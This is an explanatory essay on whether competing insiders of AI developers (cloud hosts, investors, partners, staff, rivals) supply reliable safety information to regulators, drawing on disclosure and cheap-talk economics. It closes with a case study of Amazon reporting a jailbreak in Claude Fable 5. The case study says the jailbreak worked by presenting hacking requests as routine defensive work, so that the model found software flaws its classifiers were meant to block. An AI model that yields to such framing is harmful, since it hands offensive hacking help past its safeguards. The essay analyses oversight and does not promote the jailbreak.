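# Competing insiders as a source of safety information about AI developers

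## Who knows what inside an AI developer

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. They train and test these models in private, and their staff often use a model before anyone else can. Most of what the public knows about a model's dangers therefore comes from the company that profits from it. The firms that rent computers to developers, investors, companies that build products on the models, and current and former staff also know a good deal. An *insider* is any person or organisation with non-public knowledge of a developer through past or present work, investment, supply or partnership.

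Insiders want different things. A cloud company may host a developer's model while selling a competing one, and an engineer who has resigned may still own shares that would lose value if she spoke out. Such conflicts could help the public, since one party may benefit from revealing what another wants to keep quiet. They also give people reasons to exaggerate, or to withhold a fact until revealing it helps them. How often each of these happens matters for *external oversight*, meaning scrutiny of a developer by regulators, legislators, courts, the press and *independent evaluators* (outside organisations that test its models or investigate its incidents).

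Overseers need *safety information*, meaning facts about a model's dangerous abilities, failed safeguards, incidents, or safety procedures that the developer skipped or weakened. One example is a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards are meant to block. Revenue figures and boardroom quarrels make up much of what insiders know, but they are not safety information.

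### What officials can see for themselves

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can learn about it through sources such as user reports, academic testing and competitors' scrutiny. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that none of these sources exist for a model used only inside the company. Such a model may also be riskier than the public version. Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and they can let internal models change code or start new training runs. It is unclear whether companies test these systems as thoroughly as the ones they sell. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, calls its own account of internal use speculative because outsiders have so little insight into it.

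Two US state laws from 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, give officials a limited view inside AI developers. According to Kwon and Casper, both require large developers to send officials a confidential quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the summaries come without the underlying test data, and neither law gives officials a way to check that they are true. European Union rules have a similar gap. A developer must give regulators a detailed report when it puts a model on the market, but for a purely internal model, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and notice of serious incidents.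 In nuclear power, by contrast, US inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

A bill in the US Congress would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials cannot ask for a model they do not know exists. This is perhaps the best reason to care about insiders. A tip can be useful without proving anything if it tells a regulator which document to request and from whom.

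Voluntary publication also leaves gaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in the industry, including in safety practices and pre-release testing. To grade nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute had to rely on public material and a questionnaire that five of them answered. Trade secrecy gives companies a legal ground for withholding the rest. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this secrecy shields algorithms from scrutiny and that protecting whistleblowers is one way to counter it.

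### Six kinds of insider

The table gives the usual position of each kind. Individual contracts vary a lot.

| Insider | Can observe | Usually cannot observe | Gains or loses by speaking | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Scale and timing of computing use; models it hosts | The purpose of a training run; internal safety debates | May hurt a competitor; may damage a very large customer | Hosting agreement, with confidentiality terms |
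| Investor | Finances, plans, sometimes board business | Raw test results; daily safety decisions | Loses if the company's value falls; may protect its own reputation | Investors' rights agreement; a director's duties if it has a board seat |
| Commercial partner | Failures in its own products; sometimes early versions | Training; other customers' incidents | Protects its users; may lose access to the model | Licence or resale agreement |
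| Current staff | Test results, incidents, internal models, arguments over release | Work in other teams | Risk their job and pay; may win an internal dispute | Employment and confidentiality agreements; share terms |
| Former staff | Whatever they saw before leaving | Anything since | Risk shares, lawsuits and references; may help a new employer | Exit and confidentiality agreements |
| Rival founded by former staff | Founders' old knowledge; the skill to test a competitor's public models | The competitor's current internal work | Wins customers or favourable rules; invites counter-accusations | Founders' continuing duties of secrecy; trade secret law |

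The best evidence on **cloud providers** is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, using internal documents the Commission ordered the companies to provide. Those documents run only to September 2024, so some terms will have changed. According to the study, cloud partners had access to model specifications, development methods, and developers' testing and deployment processes. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other's teams, and a respondent described them as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud partner also tracked the developer's weekly revenue trends and customer counts. Another document described a partnership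 as a multi-year "crystal ball" into the future computing needs of AI.

That is a great deal of knowledge, but most of it is commercial. A host can tell that a customer is running thousands of chips for weeks, but may not know what the resulting model can do or whether somebody cut a safety test short. An engineer working inside the developer might know, but would have to report it through two companies with an interest in avoiding conflict in the partnership.

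**Investors** see a company's finances and plans, and a few attend board meetings. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and said when it left that it would continue to receive information from the company. One person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. But a large holding does not always bring formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a class of shares that generally carries no votes and is held mostly by "strategic business partners". An investor with such shares cannot vote down a release that worries it. It can argue in private, or raise the matter outside the company and risk the value of its own stake.

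**Commercial partners** see a model in use, including failures that laboratory tests missed. They can also know things the developer does not. According to the Future of Life Institute, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced questions about the company's possible role in a US military strike, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system. But partners have a narrow view, and they can seldom tell whether a fault lies in the model or in their own product.

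**Current staff** are closest to the facts. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined whistleblowers across industries and found that at least 90% were employees of the organisation at fault. Between 57% and 67% suffered *retaliation*, meaning dismissal, loss of pay or other punishment for reporting a concern. Only 13% sought anonymity, but the true share may be higher because people who successfully leak anonymously are unlikely to appear in case studies. The high share of employees is also a reason to doubt that companies will inform on each other.

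Insiders with good access may still not report a problem. Kwon and Casper note that a whistleblower has to recognise the problem, understand why a regulator would care, and accept the risk to their career despite any legal protection. Contracts add to the risk. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports a milder example at Anthropic, where employees lose a special class of voting stock if they join a competitor. Those shares have no economic value and carry votes only on limited matters, so losing them probably deters few people from leaving.

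**Former staff** have less to lose by speaking, though agreements they signed when they left may limit what they can say. Their evidence may also be out of date. Someone who left in spring can describe the safety tests used then, but by autumn the company may have new models and procedures.

Sometimes former staff set up a **rival**. The standard example is Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, as City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* recounts, and which has become OpenAI's closest competitor. Its founders knew OpenAI first-hand up to the day they left. After that, a rival learns from people it hires and from testing the other company's public models. Almost anyone may run such tests, but few outsiders can run them as skilfully. A rival also has the plainest commercial motive of the six to make the results sound bad.

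### One company in several roles

The largest insiders belong in more than one row of the table. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each sell Anthropic computing capacity, own shares in it and buy its models, according to Zinner's analysis of the company's filing in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). FTC staff observed that all three also develop their own AI models, which may compete with their partners'. They also resell Anthropic's models through cloud marketplaces, where customers reach a model through their usual cloud supplier. These marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

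The sums AI developers spend with their partners are large enough to influence what a partner will say. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. These terms give a supplier some protection if it angers Anthropic, but none if Anthropic cannot pay, which a safety scandal could cause.

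Amazon, for example, is Anthropic's host, investor, lender, reseller and competitor. Damaging news about Anthropic might help Amazon sell its own models, but it would also cut the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic, put its loans at risk and hurt its resale income. Outsiders can't work out the net effect with much confidence, and it may differ between the department that sells cloud services and the one that builds models. Amazon can also press a complaint privately. Zinner reports that it has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion in further financing, in stages, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Those targets are unrelated to safety, but such close ties give the two companies many occasions to settle a concern between themselves.

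Anthropic also has a looser tie to SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary that rents it capacity under agreements either side will be able to cancel on 90 days' notice after early 2027. A supplier on those terms has less future income to protect, but its customer can also leave more easily if the supplier speaks out.

An *interested source* is anyone who gains or loses by what the listener comes to believe. To weigh such a source, a listener has to know its interests, and the public record of those interests is patchy. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and counted 18 relationships, of which only four were named by both Anthropic and the partner. The prospectus did not name Akamai, a supplier to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. Rijo found that large parts of the contracts Anthropic did publish are blacked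 out, including chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding.

### Routes out of the company

*Disclosure* means passing non-public information outside the organisation, with or without permission. The route affects who hears it, how fast, and whether anybody can check it.

- **A private call to an official** is the quickest. It suits a large company whose executives already know people in government. It may leave no public record, and the developer may have no chance to answer before the official acts.
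- **A formal complaint** to a regulator puts a dated allegation in writing and can start an investigation. The public may hear nothing of it for months.
- **A court filing** is slow, but a lawsuit can force the other side to produce documents and make witnesses answer under oath. The parties still pick the material that helps them win, and a judge may seal some of it.
- **A leak to the press** is a disclosure without permission, usually from an unnamed source. A reporter can examine the documents and ask the company for a reply. Readers, however, rarely learn who supplied them or why.
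- **A public resignation** has a name attached and costs the speaker a job, which makes it hard to dismiss as a commercial manoeuvre. It is often short on facts, because the speaker remains under a duty of confidentiality.

People combine these. Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, told the press under his own name how the firm harvested Facebook profiles. His account set off several federal inquiries, and Katyal describes him as one of the few technology whistleblowers to risk liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement. Some information also comes out without anyone volunteering it. The FTC staff learned what cloud partners knew because the Commission had the legal power to ask.

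### Four tests for a disclosure

An insider may repeat information that the developer has already published. It is harder to judge whether a leaked fact is new when the developer had already given it to a regulator in confidence, because the public learns it from the leak but the regulator already knew it.

The disclosure lag is the time between an event and the moment overseers or the public learn of it. Officials may learn of it long before the public does, so one case can have two lags. The deadlines for incident reports, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, give a rough idea of what lawmakers consider prompt. A warning about a skipped test is most useful before the model's release, when someone can still insist on the test.

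*Verifiable information* is a claim the receiver can check, for example against a document or a log, or by repeating a test. A reported jailbreak is verifiable because anyone with access to the model can try it. *Cheap talk* is a claim that someone can make without effort or risk and that nobody can check, such as that a competitor "does not take safety seriously". *Strategic misinformation* is a false, exaggerated or misleadingly selective claim made to gain an advantage. Selective claims are the hardest to detect because each statement in them may be true. A motive to mislead does not prove that a claim is false, since a competitor with a great deal to gain may have found a real fault.

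An overseer might respond to an insider's information by opening an investigation, issuing a subpoena, requiring a new test or ordering the developer to withdraw a model. Regulators sometimes act on false alarms and ignore true ones, so their response is weak evidence of whether the information was accurate. It does show whether the information reached somebody with the power and the will to use it.

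## When conflicting interests bring out the truth: the theory

Since the early 1980s, economists have built mathematical models in which a speaker knows something that bears on a listener's decision and cares what the listener decides. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of these models into two families: verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold facts but cannot lie, and cheap talk, in which they can claim anything without penalty. Whether a conflict between insiders helps a regulator depends heavily on which kind of claim the insiders are making.

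### Why silence can be bad news

A listener can sometimes learn everything a single biased speaker knows if the facts are verifiable. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. He can show or hide each one but cannot falsify it, perhaps because the law punishes false advertising. He earns more when the buyer buys more, and the buyer has to decide what to infer from anything the salesman leaves out.

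The same reasoning applies to an AI developer with a safety test score. Suppose every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, higher scores are safer, and the developer can either show a regulator the real score or say nothing.

1. Say the regulator first takes silence to mean an average score, 50. Any developer that scored above 50 then does better by showing its result.
2. The regulator realises that only developers below 50 are keeping quiet, so silence now suggests a score of about 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now want to show theirs.
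3. Silence now suggests about 12.5, which gives the next group a reason to speak. This goes on until only a developer with the worst possible score gains nothing by speaking, and the regulator treats silence as a score of zero.

Milgrom's own proof is shorter. The salesman can always show everything, so he never has to let a buyer underrate his product. A buyer with realistic expectations gets quality right on average. If buyers never underrate a product and are right on average, they can't overrate one either. So the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the purchase.

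This depends on a strong assumption, which Milgrom spells out, that the buyer can verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know". A regulator who has never heard of a test cannot hold its missing results against the developer. The developer may also have avoided running the test. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studies speakers who gather information in secret and have limited room to misreport it. The listener in that model is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the speaker discovered, but not what the speaker chose not to look into. Escudé also finds that speakers can benefit when others can verify their claims more easily, which gives a careful developer a selfish reason to let outsiders test its models.

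Limited attention causes a different problem. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the data, and the salesman picks the most favourable items. The buyer expects this and assumes the missing items are no better than the worst one shown. An official who has only an afternoon to read a long safety report is in a similar position, and can only guess how bad the rest of the evidence is.

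### What a second speaker adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* whether competition between biased speakers brings out all the relevant verifiable information. They found that a listener who understands the subject, knows what each speaker wants and reasons strategically may not need competition, because scepticism can be enough to bring the information out. Competition is generally not enough for a naive or poorly informed listener, but it can make up for the listener's ignorance if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

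Suppose an official knows nothing about AI and believes any proof she is shown. A developer and its rival both know how dangerous the developer's model is, and both can prove it. If she overestimates the danger, the developer loses business, so it shows her the proof. If she underestimates the danger, the rival misses a chance to win customers, so the rival shows her the proof. She doesn't have to guess what either company is hiding. She can stay wrong only if her mistake suits everyone who could correct it. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) gives the general result that the whole truth comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one speaker wants the listener to know it.

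The encyclopaedia article *Paul Milgrom* lists three conditions for this to work: the parties are equally well informed, they have verifiable evidence, and one of them prefers the decision that a fully informed listener would make. In practice, speaking must also be cheap, and the listener must be able to understand the evidence. Each of these can fail for AI developers:

- **Equal knowledge.** Rivals cannot test a competitor's internal models, and a cloud provider may not know what a training run produced.
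- **Verifiable evidence.** An engineer may remember that her manager cut a safety test short, but have no document that she can lawfully take out of the building.
- **Someone who wants the truth known.** Cloud partners that own shares in a developer would lose money in a scandal. A flaw that every developer's models share is harder still, because a company that exposes it also exposes itself.
- **Cheap speech.** Lawsuits, lost shares and lost access to models can all make speaking expensive.
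- **A capable listener.** A log of a model's outputs may mean little to an office without technical staff.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that adding speakers can even leave the listener worse off when disclosing evidence is burdensome. In its model, speakers' initial beliefs differ from the listener's, and each speaker expects that more information from anyone will, on average, bring the listener closer to the speaker's own view. A speaker who expects others to come forward therefore has less reason to disclose. For example, two cloud companies worried about the same developer might each leave it to the other to raise the concern.

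### When the listener cannot check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, wrote the standard model of cheap talk. They found that a biased speaker gives away only the range in which the truth lies, never the exact value. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a corrigendum, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct one. The theorem itself stands.)

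Suppose the risk from a model can be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a rival always wants the regulator's estimate to be 10 points too high. If the regulator believed exact numbers, a rival that knew the risk was 50 would say 60. The regulator would learn to subtract 10, so the rival would say 70, and the numbers would soon be uninformative. A rougher report can still be informative. Suppose the rival says "low" when the risk is below 30 and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low" the regulator estimates 15, the middle of that range, and on hearing "high" she estimates 65. When the risk is exactly 30, the rival would like her to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by switching words. When the risk is 20, it would like her to believe 30, which is closer to 15, so it says "low". If the rival's bias is 25 points or more, the regulator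 learns nothing even from rough reports.

A partner with the opposite bias wants the estimate 10 points too *low*, so it says "high" only when the risk is above 70. The regulator learns much more when "high" comes from the partner, because the partner wants her to underestimate the risk.

In *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), a listener consults two experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, although one round of reports still does not reveal everything. Full revelation becomes possible if the experts can rebut each other. So a regulator may gain little by asking a second rival that also wants the developer restrained, and more by asking the developer to reply. A private call to an official may leave the developer no chance to answer, in which case the regulator loses that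 advantage.

Most real decisions involve more than one question. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that two experts can then typically reveal everything, even when they disagree enormously with the listener. The listener relies on each expert where its bias does not interfere. Suppose a regulator needs to know how serious a flaw is and how long a repair would take. A rival wants the flaw to look serious but doesn't care about the repair time, while a partner wants the repair to look quick but doesn't care how serious the flaw seems. The regulator can ask the rival about the repair time and the partner about the seriousness of the flaw.

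Battaglini's 1999 draft opens with the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Environmentalists supplied plenty of evidence on health and almost ignored the economy, while the car industry talked almost entirely about jobs. Both were selective, but the House learned a good deal from hearing both. The draft also explains why it is harder to learn the truth from competing experts when only one question is at stake. Full revelation is then possible in some cases, but it fails if there is even a tiny chance that an expert has made an honest mistake.

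It is unclear how often AI insiders could play these roles. Both experts in the model know the full answer to both questions, but a rival seldom knows how long a competitor's repair will take. The listener also has to know what each expert wants, which is hard when so much of the contracts between developers and their partners is secret.

### Paying people to look

The speakers discussed so far already have the information. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask who will look for it when the employer cannot see how hard people search and can reward them only according to the decision that follows. Suppose a single investigator looks for evidence both for and against releasing a model, and earns a bonus if the findings change the decision. Once she finds a good argument against release, she has a reason to stop looking, because an equally good argument for release would cancel it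 and lose her the bonus. Two advocates, each paid if the decision favours her side, do not have this problem. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result, opposed advocates either produce more information than one unbiased agent or cost less to employ.

A company that hopes to embarrass a competitor will pay skilled people to attack that competitor's model for weeks, and the public gets the results for free. This may be the best theoretical argument for tolerating rivals with bad motives. But the market doesn't reward every useful search. A rival has little to gain from studying an obscure danger that no customer cares about, and it is unlikely to disclose the tests that the competitor's model passed.

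### How competition can reduce information

Gentzkow and Kamenica also show that competition between speakers can leave the public knowing less than collusion would. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that works well for 20% of patients, and each must choose whether to let patients find out if its drug would work for them. Half the patients will always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if the better drug has more than a 50% chance of working well. The table shows each company's share of all patients.

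| | Company B stays silent | Company B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A stays silent** | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| **Company A reveals** | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

A does better by staying silent whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both stay silent and sell to 25% each, although they would sell to 34% each if they agreed to reveal. If each company can test the *other's* drug, each wants to publish what it finds about its competitor, and patients can learn everything.

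Competition never leaves the public with less information than collusion would if each speaker can, acting alone, bring about any more informative outcome that the speakers could produce together. Otherwise, the result depends on what the speakers want. Public AI models come fairly close to meeting this condition because competitors can test one another's products. Internal models do not, because each developer can reveal information only about its own. Competition is therefore likely to expose more about the models on sale than about the ones companies keep to themselves.

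The order in which people speak also matters. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when speakers take turns, each may withhold something it would like known, because disclosing it would lead others to reveal things it wants hidden. Two AI developers that know of each other's failures could both stay silent about them for this reason, without discussing it. Competition authorities counter similar silence in cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses.

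Competing on speed can also leave readers with worse information. In another of their examples, two news firms choose between publishing quickly and checking carefully. Careful checking gives readers better information, but the delay can show that a firm's reporters are slow. If one firm checks and the other rushes, the careful firm can expect only a quarter of the future customers. When neither firm cares much about the public interest, both rush. Reporters who compete for a leak from an AI company face a similar temptation to publish before checking carefully.

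All this assumes that nobody can hide a useful fact among useless messages. Gentzkow and Kamenica state this assumption explicitly, but it is optimistic for any dispute between companies with large public relations departments.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

These models assume that the listener is paying attention. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes how legislators with little time oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself, for example by examining a sample of an agency's decisions. In "fire alarm" oversight, it leaves most of the monitoring to citizens and interest groups, by setting up rules that let them inspect decisions, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or Congress.

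McCubbins and Schwartz argue that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms. Legislators who patrol spend much of their time on decisions that trouble nobody and can still miss the ones that do. With an alarm, others do the searching, and legislators get the credit for fixing the problems they find. Critics had complained that Congress neglected oversight, and McCubbins and Schwartz replied that the critics were looking only for patrols.

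A regulator that waits for insiders to report on AI developers is relying on fire alarms, whereas US nuclear inspectors are closer to a police patrol. The main difficulty with alarms in AI is that the people who know about a danger are often not the people it would hurt. A farmer can tell when an agency has wrongly refused him a payment, and he has reason to complain. But the public cannot notice a danger in a model it has never heard of, and the engineers and partners who can notice it may lose money by reporting it. Alarms also suit harms that are small enough to put right afterwards, but a complaint that arrives after a catastrophic failure is of little use.

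Officials can combine insider reports with inspections. Reports can help inspectors decide where to look, and occasional unannounced inspections make it riskier for a developer to hide problems and for a rival to invent them.

### An illustrative example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much a regulator should change her mind when different sources speak or stay silent. Suppose 10% of new models have a serious flaw, so among 1,000 models, 100 are flawed and 900 are sound.

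A rival gains by reporting flaws, so some of its reports may be false. If 100 of 1,000 systems have a flaw, and the rival reports one in 90% of the flawed systems and 30% of the others, it makes 90 true reports and 270 false ones. A system it reports therefore has a 25% chance (90 in 360) of having a flaw.

A commercial partner loses by speaking, so it reports only 30% of real flaws, but it also raises a false alarm over only 1% of sound models. With 100 flawed models and 900 sound ones, it makes 30 true reports and 9 false ones, so a reported flaw has a 77% chance of being real. The partner's reports are therefore much more credible, though it leaves most flaws unreported.

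| What the regulator hears | Flawed models | Sound models | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival reports | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| Partner reports | 30 | 9 | 77% |
| Both report independently | 27 | 2.7 | 91% |
| Rival reports, partner stays silent | 63 | 267.3 | 19% |
| Rival stays silent | 10 | 630 | 1.6% |
| Partner stays silent | 70 | 891 | 7.3% |

The rival's silence, by contrast, is stronger evidence than the partner's. The rival would almost certainly have spoken up about a real flaw, so its silence cuts the chance of a flaw from 10% to 1.6%. The partner usually says nothing whether or not there is a flaw, so its silence only lowers the chance to 7.3%. The 1.6% figure assumes that the rival could examine the model. If the model is internal and the rival has never seen it, the rival's silence is not evidence and the chance stays at 10%.

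The 91% for two reports holds only if each source reached its view independently. If the partner is repeating what it heard from the rival, its report adds nothing and the chance is still 25%. A regulator who treated the two reports as independent would then be badly overconfident. So it is worth asking a source how it learned something, even when its identity and motives are clear.

The partner's credibility also depends heavily on its 1% false-alarm rate. If it raised false alarms about 5% of sound models, its report would mean a 40% chance of a flaw instead of 77%. Nobody has good measurements of these rates for AI companies, and a partner that also sells a competing model may sometimes behave more like a rival.

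A report from a source that nobody trusts can still be useful if the regulator can check it, because the source's motive hardly matters after the check. Suppose the regulator repeats the test that the rival described, and that the test finds 90% of real flaws and wrongly finds one in 5% of sound models. If the repeated test finds a flaw, the chance that the model has one rises from 25% to 86%. If it doesn't, the chance drops to about 3%.

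### Predictions

The models suggest several things to look for in real cases, though a handful of cases can't settle any of them:

- Rivals should report too much. They should raise many alarms about competitors' public models, and a fair share of these should turn out to be minor or wrong. If rivals often knew of serious flaws in competitors' models and kept quiet, that would count against this prediction and suggest a truce.
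- Partners and investors should report too little, and should prefer to complain in private. Their rare public warnings should usually be right. A partner's false alarm would be a surprise, unless the partner also competes with the developer.
- Claims that others can check should hold up better, and should more often lead to a useful response, than claims about a company's character or intentions. If officials act just as readily on claims that they cannot check, the channel is easier to abuse than the disclosure models imply.
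- Insiders' reports should reveal more about public models than internal ones. What does come out about internal models should come mainly from current and former staff.
- Flaws that all developers share should stay hidden for longer than flaws in one company's model, because no competitor gains an advantage by pointing them out.

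## Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In June 2026 Amazon told the US government that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, an AI model that Anthropic had released two days earlier. The next day the government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw the model worldwide. Theory suggests that a partner with a large stake in a developer will rarely report on it but will usually be right when it does. Amazon was right about the basic facts, but it is much less clear that those facts justified the order.

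### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, alongside a restricted version called Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected companies use its Mythos models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Amazon had been one of the first 12 partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so it had stronger safeguards, including *classifiers*, small AI systems that monitor conversations and block what look like requests for help with hacking.

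Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None of them had found a *universal jailbreak*, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. Anthropic said at launch that it could not rule out narrower ones. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release date several times and officials had not objected.

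Amazon's researchers soon found a narrow jailbreak. When they presented the task as routine defensive work, Fable 5 identified software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Then, on Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos, largely because cyberattacks threaten the financial system.

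Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Anthropic had most of a day to examine the problem and chose to argue if the official is right, but had hardly any time to do anything except argue if the source is right.

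A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., imposing *export controls*, rules that normally restrict what a company may send abroad. Anthropic now needed government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even one who was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

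Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, after the public had been without the model for about 18 days.

Officials and the public both found out quickly in this case. Officials heard about the jailbreak within two days of the model's release. The public learned of the order from Anthropic on June 12, and of Amazon's part in it on June 13, when the technology news outlet The Information reported Jassy's calls. That report was based on a leak, and according to GeekWire, the sources were two people familiar with the conversations.

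### What Amazon stood to gain or lose

Press reports in June put Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $13 billion or more, but the true figure may already have been higher. Amazon's filings, as EconoTimes summarises them, record $8 billion in notes that convert into shares, then $5 billion in each of two funding rounds in the second quarter of 2026, which adds up to $18 billion by June 30.

The stake was worth far more than Amazon had paid for it. Amazon does not publish its percentage, but Fortune (2026) cites estimates in the mid-to-high teens. Anthropic's latest funding round had valued the company at $965 billion, so a 15% stake would have been worth about $145 billion. Changes in that value strongly affect Amazon's reported profits. For the second quarter, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income, mostly from Anthropic, compared with $27.5 billion of operating income.

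Amazon also resells Claude models, through a service called Bedrock, so the shutdown took a new product off its own shelves.

Amazon also had interests that conflicted with Anthropic's. It has its own competing models, called Nova, and a few months before the warning it invested in OpenAI. It bought $15 billion of OpenAI preferred stock in the first quarter of 2026, according to an Amazon filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). A further $35 billion was to follow if certain conditions were met, according to BriefGlance's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in OpenAI, Deepens AI Infrastructure Tie*, and Amazon became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute OpenAI's platform for businesses. GeekWire reports that analysts at the investment bank William Blair estimated that OpenAI's use of Amazon's cloud could bring in about $17 billion a year. Jassy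 wrote that he expected OpenAI to be "one of the big winners in AI".

So Amazon could have gained something if customers moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, but it would probably have lost more. If its stake in Anthropic was worth $145 billion, a 1% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost it about $1.5 billion. Its OpenAI shares would have had to rise by nearly 10% to make up for that, if they were still worth roughly what it had paid. Anthropic was also the larger customer for Amazon's chips. Amazon announced in its first-quarter results that Anthropic would take up to five gigawatts of chip capacity and OpenAI about two. The warning also came at a bad time for an investor in Anthropic, which had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

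This makes it hard to explain the warning as an attempt to damage a competitor. Amazon may have had other selfish reasons to speak. It sells cloud services to the government and wants officials to trust it. It also resold Fable 5, so if criminals had used the jailbreak, Amazon might have had to explain why it kept quiet. An investor might also report a flaw to protect its stake, if it expects an early fix to cost less than a later scandal. There is no direct evidence for any of these motives, and Amazon could have had all of them as well as a simple concern about cyberattacks.

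Herrera and Nolan say it is unknown whether Jassy expected such a drastic response, but that he would almost certainly have been aware of the bad feeling between Anthropic and the administration. The financial damage was limited. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the ban barely moved its central forecast for Anthropic's share sale, and Anthropic priced its shares on November 18.

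### Conflicting accounts of why Amazon spoke

Accounts differ on how the warning came about. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy raised his team's findings on a call with White House officials that had already been arranged to discuss something else. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico report in which a source familiar with Amazon's discussions said that officials had requested feedback on the new model. Nolan adds that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests in response to such a request or on its own initiative.

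Both accounts could be partly true. Officials may have asked Amazon in general terms what it thought of Fable 5, and Jassy may then have answered during an unrelated call. It would still be useful to know which account is closer to the truth. If Amazon volunteered the warning, a partner with a lot to lose chose to speak up, as anyone relying on insiders would hope. If officials asked for it, the case is better evidence that asking insiders is useful.

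Both versions come from unnamed people close to Amazon, and both make the company look less like an informer, because they say it either disclosed something by accident or answered a question from its government. Amazon had a reason to care about this. According to one of its engineers, colleagues were already joking that the company had "snitched" on Anthropic.

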